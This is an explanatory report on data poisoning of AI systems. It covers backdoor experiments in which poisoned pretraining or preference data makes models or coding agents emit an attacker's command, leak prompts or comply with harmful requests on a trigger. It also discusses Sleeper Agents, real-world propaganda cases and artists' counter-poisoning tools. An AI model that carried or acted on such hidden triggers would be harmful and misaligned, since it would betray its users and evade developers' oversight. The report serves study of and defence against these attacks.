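| Company's file paths | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

These figures, averaged over three runs, are the share of prompts for which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. For a single attempt, the largest model's rates were 1.8 per cent for the rare string and 50.9 per cent for the file paths. Which measure is relevant depends on how often the agent encounters the trigger.

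The wording of the poison also made a large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how some system worked. When the documents instead showed example conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the largest model's rate for file paths was only 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they did not test directly, that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not something the model has learned as a fact. Whether or not that is right, the result is a problem for developers, because plain prose is harder to filter out than fake transcripts.

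Much smaller doses mostly failed. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents, one run of the largest model produced it for 1.4 per cent of prompts, and the smaller models almost never did. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the small model produced it for 0.6 per cent of prompts, the medium model for 20.8 per cent and the large model for 0.8 per cent.

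If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, the last three figures should be similar, because that number was the same each time. But they differ, and the differences don't follow the poisoned share, which was highest for the smallest model. The most likely explanation is chance, because each figure comes from one run. Even at the full dose, results from three runs of the medium model with the file-path trigger ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

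The low-dose runs therefore can't show whether this kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They show that 250 documents of this kind were not enough to produce this behaviour at these sizes. That doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which measured gibberish straight after pretraining, but it affects estimates of what an attacker would have to do. Graf and colleagues' figures implied that an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments on web pages to get 250 documents into a training set. Getting 2,500 in would take about 63,000 comments, and the attack would still rarely work.

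### When the share matters

The proportion of training data that is poisoned should matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Clean data on every subject would counteract that damage, whereas little of it contradicts a backdoor.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage. They pretrained models with and without corrupted data, keeping everything else the same, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

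> Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data. C and a are numbers fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length.

In theory, the exponent a should be 2. Training on clean data leaves the model at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A small share of poison, ε, moves the model a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the loss changes smoothly with the amount of poison. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, so the smoothness assumption must fail in real training.

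Halder and colleagues' explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry a lot of the useful information in the data. Limiting how much any one example counts protects a learner from poison but loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, which makes the relationship uneven. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in step with the size of the model, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful. A larger q means that extreme examples are rarer.

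If q is 4, the two exponents are two-thirds and 1.5. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size would then reduce the damage about 22-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second. It is still a hypothesis that this simplified model applies to real language models.

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

A study of medical misinformation in the journal *Nature Medicine* reported harmful effects when false text made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens. That is about six times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. The two studies planted different things and judged success differently, so the comparison doesn't show that medical falsehoods are six times harder to plant than gibberish. The table shows how much four other studies differ.

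| Study | Poison | Share of the data | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% of tokens for the largest model | Rise in average perplexity after the trigger, before any later training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million tokens, in their smallest dose with a clear effect | 0.001% of tokens | Share of a finished chatbot's answers that were gibberish |
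| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% of tokens | Share of prompts for which a finished agent produced a command at least once in 32 attempts |
| Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 examples, each used five times | 0.5% to 2% of examples | Scores for harmful or biased answers and insecure code |

The number of poisoned documents is an imprecise measure of dose because documents vary in length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, roughly an eighth the length of Souly and colleagues'. Measured in tokens, the dose that barely worked on the agent was slightly larger than the one that reliably produced gibberish.

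Shares are also hard to compare, because researchers divide by different totals. One per cent of a fine-tuning set may be 50 short examples, while one per cent of a pretraining set may be billions of tokens. Neither the count nor the share of poisoned examples shows how many times the model trains on them. A developer who goes through a dataset five times trains the model on every poisoned example five times.

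Attack success is even harder to compare across studies, because they measure it differently. An average rise in perplexity shows that a model's text has broken down, but not what percentage of attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also used perplexity, but they had a separate model score each answer and counted it as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. The safest comparisons are between runs within one study that differ in only one respect.

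### Does poison survive alignment training?

Alignment training, the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining, might remove a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their poisoned models on good answers and then applying direct preference optimization. The result depended on the attack's goal.

| Attack | Trigger | After alignment training, with 0.1% of the data poisoned |
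|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the text of a private prompt | Yes | Persisted, and worked better in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

The gibberish attack also persisted when the poisoned share of the data was a hundred times smaller, at 0.001 per cent. In the attack on private prompts, the backdoor revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten request meant to make an unpoisoned model repeat its instructions, except in the smallest model.

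The first three behaviours probably survive alignment training because none of its examples show what to do after the trigger, and few if any concern the products the attacker chose. By contrast, the training is designed to stop models from answering harmful requests. The trigger still affected the models poisoned to answer them, which often produced incoherent text when it appeared. Zhang and colleagues thought their models might have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer, because they had received only about 5 per cent of the training of a full OLMo model. A more capable model might therefore behave differently.

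Further ordinary training on clean data also weakens a backdoor, though slowly. After poisoning Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger gradually became less likely to make the model switch to German. The speed of this decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to explain why. Clean training also made the model less likely to react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. This helps the attacker, because accidental activations might alert a developer to the backdoor.

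The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also tried a stand-in for alignment training that taught models to answer in English even when asked in German. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This test favoured the developer, because the new examples taught the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues say they did not show an attack surviving realistic alignment training.

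The best-known evidence that backdoors can last comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family backdoors such as writing secure code when the prompt stated one year and vulnerable code when it stated the next. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the backdoors could resist fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

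That study showed what can happen once a backdoor is well established, but it was a weaker test of data poisoning. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the researchers installed the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An outsider who can only post on the web would find that hard to do.

Hu and colleagues come closer to joining the two lines of work, because they poisoned only their agents' pretraining data and the resulting behaviour was harmful. In the largest model, the file-path backdoor worked for 92.0 per cent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The rate was much lower before fine-tuning, apparently because the model had not yet learned the format of the conversations. The agents almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger, and they did as well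 as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks.

These results may not carry over to commercial models. The largest agent had 4 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe leading models as orders of magnitude bigger. The command was also fixed text. It would be much harder to train a coding agent to insert a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits, and they did not test this. Their pipeline also left out mid-training, the stage in which Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 train on carefully chosen text, so its effect on poison is unknown.

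### Poisoning the alignment stages themselves

An attacker who can tamper with the later datasets doesn't need earlier poison to survive. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned preference data could create a "universal jailbreak backdoor", a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind. Their attack worked through the reward model, which learned from the poisoned rankings to score harmful answers higher when the trigger was present. Other researchers later found that direct preference optimization was easier to poison than the older method of training with a reward model.

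Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied poisoning at more than one stage of post-training, using four open models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, they fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples, which is 2 per cent of them and less than 0.4 per cent of the whole set, was enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

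Clean preference training with either method then reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. But when the preference data was also poisoned with the same trigger, the backdoor came back.

With direct preference optimization, poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference pairs worked better than poisoning either alone. In the smallest model, poisoning even 4 per cent of the fine-tuning refusals had no effect by itself, and poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8 per cent. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the pairs gave 100 per cent. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a better use of the same total budget, which is slightly imprecise because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. More importantly, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples still had an effect after a stage that seemed to have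 removed them.

With a reward model, the attack worked only when both the fine-tuning data and the preference data were poisoned. Poisoning 5 per cent of the preference data alone did almost nothing. When the fine-tuning data had also been poisoned, the attack worked in the larger models but not in the smallest. A clean round of direct preference optimization between the two poisoned stages largely prevented the attack, so the order of training can matter as much as the amount of poisoned data.

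These results all assume one attacker who can reach two datasets and uses the same trigger in both. Sanderson and colleagues also tested separate attackers who used different triggers and knew nothing about each other, and found that the later attack mostly overrode the earlier one. With direct preference optimization, the first attacker's trigger still made answers slightly more harmful, while with a reward model it had no measurable effect. Two unrelated attackers are therefore much less of a threat than one who can reach both datasets, such as an insider or a contractor who supplies both kinds of data.

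The researchers could see the backdoor fade and return only because they had chosen the trigger phrase and could test it after every stage. A developer would not know which phrase to test. Even a developer who knew the phrase could test it after the first round of clean training, see a success rate of zero, and wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone, when later training on poisoned preference data could bring it back.

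## Who has poisoned AI systems outside the laboratory?

To confirm a case of data poisoning, investigators need evidence that someone meant to change a model's behaviour, that their data reached its training set, and that the model changed as a result. Researchers who poison a model in an experiment know all of this, but investigators looking at a real system rarely do.

Each of the three requirements rules out a common mistake. Bad data may be accidental. A chatbot that repeats a lie may have retrieved it from the web while answering, without any change to its weights. An attacker may also get data into a training set without affecting the model. On the public evidence, none of the best-known cases clearly meets all three.

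| Case | Intent to change a model | Data reached training | Model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers and Gmail's filter, 2017–18 | Yes | Probably | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Yes, for some users | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | Unknown | Plausible | Not shown |
| ByteDance's intern, 2024 | Yes, according to the company | Perhaps no data involved | Training disrupted |
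| The Pravda network | Likely | Not shown | Not shown |
| Chinese state media | Not shown | Yes | Yes in an experiment, probably in commercial models |

### Gmail, Tay and VirusTotal

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can mark a message as spam or as legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", hoping to shift the filter in their favour. Google, where Bursztein led research on abuse, saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The reports probably reached the filter's training data unless Google removed them first, but Google has not published how far they shifted the filter, if at all.

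Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it began posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as poisoning, but it is not clear that any training took place. Some of the worst messages required no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed. Other offensive messages appeared without that command, and Microsoft had advertised that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. But the company never explained whether conversations changed the model's weights or whether Tay only stored phrases to reuse later. If it only stored phrases, the attack was closer to memory poisoning than to training data poisoning.

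The VirusTotal case is weaker. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus programs to scan, and security companies use the results to label training data. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed ransomware samples that all had the same compile time. Someone had turned one file into many variants with a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Some of the variants would not run, but antivirus programs still classified them as the same ransomware.

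The uploader may have wanted to corrupt the detectors, but a criminal checking which variants escaped detection would have uploaded the same files, and a curious researcher might have too. The classifications are also inconclusive, because a program that labels a broken copy of ransomware as ransomware may be detecting code that the copy shares with the original. Better evidence of poisoning would be a detector that started flagging harmless files after training on the variants.

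Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed that such an attack is possible, at least in the laboratory. They added small malicious patterns to harmless programs, which made antivirus tools label the programs as malware. Classifiers then learned from these wrong labels.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. According to online rumours, the sabotage had affected 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said the rumours were exaggerated and its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

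ByteDance did not say how the interference worked. Unconfirmed accounts describe tampering with the code that ran the training jobs, not with the examples the model learned from. If these accounts are right, the incident was not data poisoning, but someone with that much access to a training run might also be able to edit its data. The company announced the dismissal only after rumours had spread, so other companies may have had similar incidents that never became public.

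### The Pravda network

People who argue that states already poison AI models usually point to the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda and are unconnected to the older site pravda.ru. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by the news-rating company NewsGuard, describes about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The sites copy all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, and publish it in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that first identified the network, found that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs it.

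The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year, and thought the true figure was probably higher. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The non-profit concluded that the network probably existed to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

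That inference is reasonable but indirect. A contractor paid by the article might also publish millions of pages that nobody reads. NewsGuard adds a statement by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has republished Dougan's fabricated stories, but that does not mean he controls it.

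The network is large enough to plant claims in a model if its articles reach the training data. In the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, about a million tokens of text supported each planted claim. At 500 tokens per article, that is 2,000 articles, less than 0.1% of the network's annual output. But the researchers trained their models on only 100 billion tokens, and developers' filters and duplicate removal might discard many of the network's articles.

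#### Two audits with different answers

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted them about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither.

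*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found far fewer repeated false claims. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running four sessions with each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Google's Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5 per cent of its answers.

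Some of the gap comes from how the two teams asked and scored their questions. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation, and it counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer included a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. However, their own study covered few claims and asked the same 13 prompts 32 times each, so its results are a limited guide to how chatbots handle Russian disinformation in general.

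The two studies' results are closer on how often the chatbots cited the network. NewsGuard found links to its false stories in 56 of 450 answers, or 12 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues found links to its sites in 34 of 416 answers, or 8 per cent, and nearly all of those 34 came from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim. In most of the others, the chatbots warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to disinformation, but in about a third of them they presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

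All 34 answers came from prompts about obscure claims, such as detailed stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and none came from prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced references to the Pravda network across all kinds of prompts. That does not quite follow, because poisoned training data should also work best on obscure subjects. A data void does not rule out manipulation either, because an attacker could look for subjects with little coverage and publish material on them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Alyukov and colleagues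 doubt that the Pravda network does this, since it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western media also cover.

### Live search or training?

The dates of the cited articles are better evidence against a training effect. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot answered a question by citing a Pravda article from 20 February. Developers take months to train and release a model, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through a web search rather than learning about it in training.

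A search engine can send a new article to a chatbot within hours. An article in a training set may take a year to have any effect, but it can then influence answers even when the chatbot isn't connected to the web. Viginum found that the network uses search engine optimisation, which helps with live search but not obviously with training. NewsGuard describes the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data", although it also warns about training.

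Two of the ten chatbots in the audit did not cite sources, and both still repeated at least one false claim. Those claims may have come from their training data. But NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, and a model may also repeat a false story that was not in its training data if the question assumes the story is true.

More recent audits support these findings. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. Each model gave 128 answers on false or contested claims and repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of them. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of those repeats, and Claude in 28 per cent. The rates are much higher than in the 2025 studies, but GDI chose only subjects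 with such a data void.

In one test, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral's answer was yes, "as of August 2026", while Claude's answer cited Russian state media from 19 July and noted that it could not find independent confirmation. These answers must also have come from live search. When GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, the answers ranged from accepting the claim to finding no evidence for it.

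GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that the block was useless. The result also doesn't show that the claims were already in the model's weights, since sites outside the list may have repeated them.

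The think tank Demos found a similar problem with the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models, and about one in six supported or amplified the outlet's claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Demos calls the tactic "RAG poisoning" (after retrieval-augmented generation), a more accurate name than data poisoning.

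Researchers could test for a training effect by asking the same questions with web search turned off. They would also need another model for comparison, such as a version trained before the stories appeared or one trained on the same data without the network's articles. Usually only the developer can make the second kind.

### State media in training data

The evidence that propaganda affects training is much stronger for Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched text from about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

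They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share was about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text.

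Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that models had memorised the articles. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models complete substantially more of these phrases.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by further pretraining an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The effect is probably smaller in normal training, where state media is mixed with far more text from other sources.

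Commercial models show the pattern expected if state media had influenced them. GPT-3.5 described China's institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models described the government more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that either result could have other explanations, but argue that the influence of state media best fits the evidence as a whole.

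Smaller languages may be more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. In *TildeOpen LLM*, a paper on a Latvian company's model for European languages, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report still finding anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian data after blocking known propaganda sites.

This evidence meets two of the requirements for a confirmed case better than anything known about the Pravda network: the text is in training data, and it can change a model. But it does not show intent. China's government wrote the articles for human readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the articles' influence on models has so far been unintentional. They call it "conceptually similar" to data poisoning and worry that governments will now do it on purpose.

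### Plans to influence chatbots in 2026

*Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. Its staff planned Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence what people believe and what chatbots say. In a planning document for a project aimed at Germany, the agency claimed that 200,000 web pages already existed and set monthly targets of editing 100 articles and using them to "train" six AI platforms.

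European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they believed the files were genuine, and Bloomberg used internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. The files are therefore good evidence of intent, and much more direct evidence of it than the Pravda network's lack of readers, but they don't show that any model changed. The planners may not have meant training in the technical sense, because their target was monthly and an outsider can't make six companies retrain their models every month. They may have meant getting the articles into search results, or feeding them to chatbots in conversation.

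Governments can also hire marketing companies. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports on the Hanover Institute, a website that the American advertising firm Piro runs with Israeli funding. The site published more than 100 articles in its first month, each with a question as its headline, and a detection tool classified all three that Gault tested as AI-written. It includes a file that makes its pages easier for language models to read. It is less secretive than the Russian projects because it discloses who distributes the material, as US law requires. Like them, it appears to target answers based on live web searches, and there is no evidence that it has changed a model's weights.

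### Motives, access and targets

States have the money and patience to publish millions of pages without knowing which will reach a training set. They are most likely to target models' answers about wars, elections and governments, especially in languages with little independent news. An intelligence service might prefer to plant a backdoor in a coding model that a rival government uses. That would require more precise access, perhaps through a recruited employee or a supplier of training data.

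Criminals usually want money soon, so they have more reason to attack a system that retrains often and whose decisions they can observe. A spammer can mark messages as spam or not spam, then send a test email to see whether the filter lets it through. Fraud detectors and malware classifiers are similar targets. Criminals have less reason to poison a language model's pretraining data, although a scammer might profit if a coding assistant recommended a fake website.

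A company that wants a model to recommend its products or criticise a rival's can publish reviews and articles without breaking into anything, and marketing firms sell help with this. Piro advertises that it maps the Reddit threads, video transcripts and product reviews that models use. Fake reviews written to mislead a model would be poisoning if they reached its training data, but accurate product information would not, even if the company hopes that models will learn from it. A company that pays for fake reviews would probably rather influence search-based answers this month than a new model next year.

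Insiders need the least money because they already have access. Their motive might be a grievance, a bribe, political conviction or pressure from a government. They are most likely to target the small fine-tuning and preference datasets. Other people poison data openly to protest against AI companies, using projects such as Poison Fountain, the Reddit group r/poison and Nightshade, a tool for artists.

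### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

The simplest explanation is that attacks are rare. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used their expired-domain attack, but they checked only two datasets, and a backdoor in a commercial model would be much harder to find.

Finding no attacks is stronger evidence that they are rare when the checks are better. If a developer's checks independently catch each attack with probability d, the chance that all of n attacks go unnoticed is (1 − d)ⁿ. Ten attacks would all escape about 60 per cent of the time if d were 5 per cent, but only about once in a thousand times if it were 50 per cent. Developers could estimate d by having one team plant harmless poison in a test run and another try to find it. If the second team finds nearly all of it and real searches find nothing, similar attacks are probably rare.

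Companies may also know of attacks but not disclose them, because disclosure could embarrass them, alarm customers or teach other attackers what works. Google and OpenAI publish reports on hostile users, but those that Alyukov and colleagues cite concern people who use chatbots for tasks such as phishing, translation and work on malware. These reports contain little information about how often anyone tries to poison the companies' training data. Outside inspectors with access to internal incident records could compare those records with what the companies have made public. If the records contained many more cases, under-reporting would explain at least part of the shortage of known attacks.

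Alternatively, poisoning may not be worth the trouble. A propagandist who wants a chatbot to repeat a story can publish it, wait for a search engine to find it and check the chatbot's answer the same week. An attacker who targets pretraining may wait a year and never learn whether the text survived filtering. If slow feedback is the main deterrent, poisoning attempts should be most common where feedback is quick, and the repeated attacks on Gmail fit that prediction. Attempts to poison pretraining data should also become more common if chatbots get better at rejecting unreliable search results, because the easier method would stop working.

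Whether many poisoning attacks have gone unnoticed probably depends on the type of attacker. There is little reason to suppose that propagandists have carried out many hidden ones, because publishing material for AI systems to find through live search is much quicker and its effects are easier to check. Backdoor attacks are harder to count because their designers want them to stay hidden, and nobody has published the detection rates that would show whether they are rare or just unnoticed.

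## Can poisoning be turned against people who train on data they took?

A training algorithm fits the examples it receives, regardless of how its operator got them. Poisoning can therefore harm a company that scrapes an artist's portfolio against the artist's wishes, or a criminal group that trains its own model on stolen files. In ISO/IEC 27000 terms, the dataset is the scraper's asset, and an artist who poisons it is the threat actor.

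Models trained on data taken without permission are in some ways easier to poison than other models. Whoever took the data can hardly ask the owner for file hashes or a record of who changed what. The owner can also publish only poisoned copies and keep the clean originals private, although a thief who breaks into the owner's computer may get the originals.

Owners may use poisoning to damage a model trained on their data, to prove that someone used the data, or to stop a rival from copying their own model.

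### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that lets artists poison their own pictures against text-to-image models. The artist picks a subject, such as dogs, and an unrelated one, such as cats. The program then slightly changes the pixels of a real dog photograph until the features an image model calculates from it resemble those of a typical cat picture, much as in the feature collisions of Shafahi and colleagues. The picture still looks like a dog and its caption is correct, but a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when asked for dogs.

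The attack works because even huge datasets contain relatively few pictures of most subjects. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, has 600 million captioned images, but over 92 per cent of the subjects that Shan and colleagues counted appear in the captions of fewer than 240,000 of them. In their tests on Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, 100 poisoned pictures per subject made the model draw the wrong thing 85 per cent of the time. Pictures with plainly false captions also worked, but the attacker needed 500 to 1,000 of them. The damage spread to related words, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a "dog".

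Those 100 pictures made up about 0.1 per cent of the training data, because the researchers were updating a finished model with 100,000 new images rather than training one on billions. When they trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the subject, averaging 2 per cent of it. Unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, Nightshade has to outweigh the effect of clean data, because every clean picture of a dog counteracts it.

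About 282,000 images in LAION-Aesthetic relate to the word "fantasy". At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, it would take about 5,600 pictures to poison that word in a model trained on the whole collection. A large group of artists could produce that many, but most individual artists could not.

Shan and colleagues also attacked 250 subjects at once, using 100 poisoned pictures for each, and the model became much worse even at subjects they hadn't targeted. However, the 25,000 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the data.

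Simple filters did not stop the attack. Discarding images with an unusually high loss removed 47 per cent of the poisoned pictures and 10 per cent of the clean ones, but enough poisoned pictures remained for the attack to work. The researchers thought a filter designed to detect the poison might do better. Developers also have more time, because once an artist has published a picture, anyone who keeps a copy can go on trying new ways to detect or remove the changes.

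### Faulty code and false news

Poison Fountain, the source of the faulty code that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran through StarCoder2's filters, began in January 2026. According to Futurism, website owners hide links to the project's material in their pages, and the project promises a "practically endless stream" of it. A separate program called Miasma makes this easier. It sends scrapers Poison Fountain's data and several links back to itself, so a crawler without safeguards keeps collecting more.

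It is not clear how many sites use either one. The filters let through nearly all of the code, but a developer who works out which addresses serve the poison can make the crawler skip them and still collect the rest of the site. Nightshade is harder to avoid this way, because the poison is inside the picture the artist wants to protect.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a milder option. It feeds unwanted crawlers pages that are based on real scientific facts but unrelated to the site being crawled (Schneier on Security, *AI Data Poisoning*, 2025). This is meant to waste the crawlers' time without spreading falsehoods, though nobody has shown that it avoids spreading them.

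Members of the Reddit community r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, post false stories instead. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In June, members posted that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance bit him. One post gave Vance's age as 205, so a human reader would see the joke. But for a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary saying Trump had died on 7 June.

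As with the Pravda network, the dates point to live search rather than training. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false summary on 25 June, only 18 days after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo also uses models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The posts may still end up in future training sets, but so may the news articles that explain the hoax.

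### Proving that a model used a dataset

Data owners can gather evidence that a model trained on their data by planting a secret that the model should know only if it did. The simplest way is to include the secret word for word, but a developer can stop a model from reciting its training text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to teach a model a secret that never appears in the data.

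The owner first generates a secret prompt and a short secret response from random tokens. The owner then uses their own language model to calculate the gradient that training on this secret would produce, and searches for other texts that produce nearly the same gradient. This is the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images. It is harder with text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. The search therefore adjusts the probability of each token at each position, and chooses actual tokens only at the end. The owner scatters the resulting texts through the dataset before publishing it.

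To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's ℓ most likely predictions. If the model never trained on the dataset, it can match a random token only by luck, with probability ℓ/V, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. For a total of n secret tokens, the probability of at least k lucky matches is

> p = Σ C(n, j) (ℓ/V)ʲ (1 − ℓ/V)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n

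where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of n. This probability is the p-value.

In one test, Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets, each with a five-token response, for 20 tokens in total. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens. If the owner counts a match whenever the correct token is among the model's top 20 predictions, each token has a 1 in 2,457 chance of matching by luck. Even three matches would give a p-value of about 1 in 13 million. The p-value for their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was about 10⁻⁵⁵, although less than 0.005 per cent of its training tokens were poisoned.

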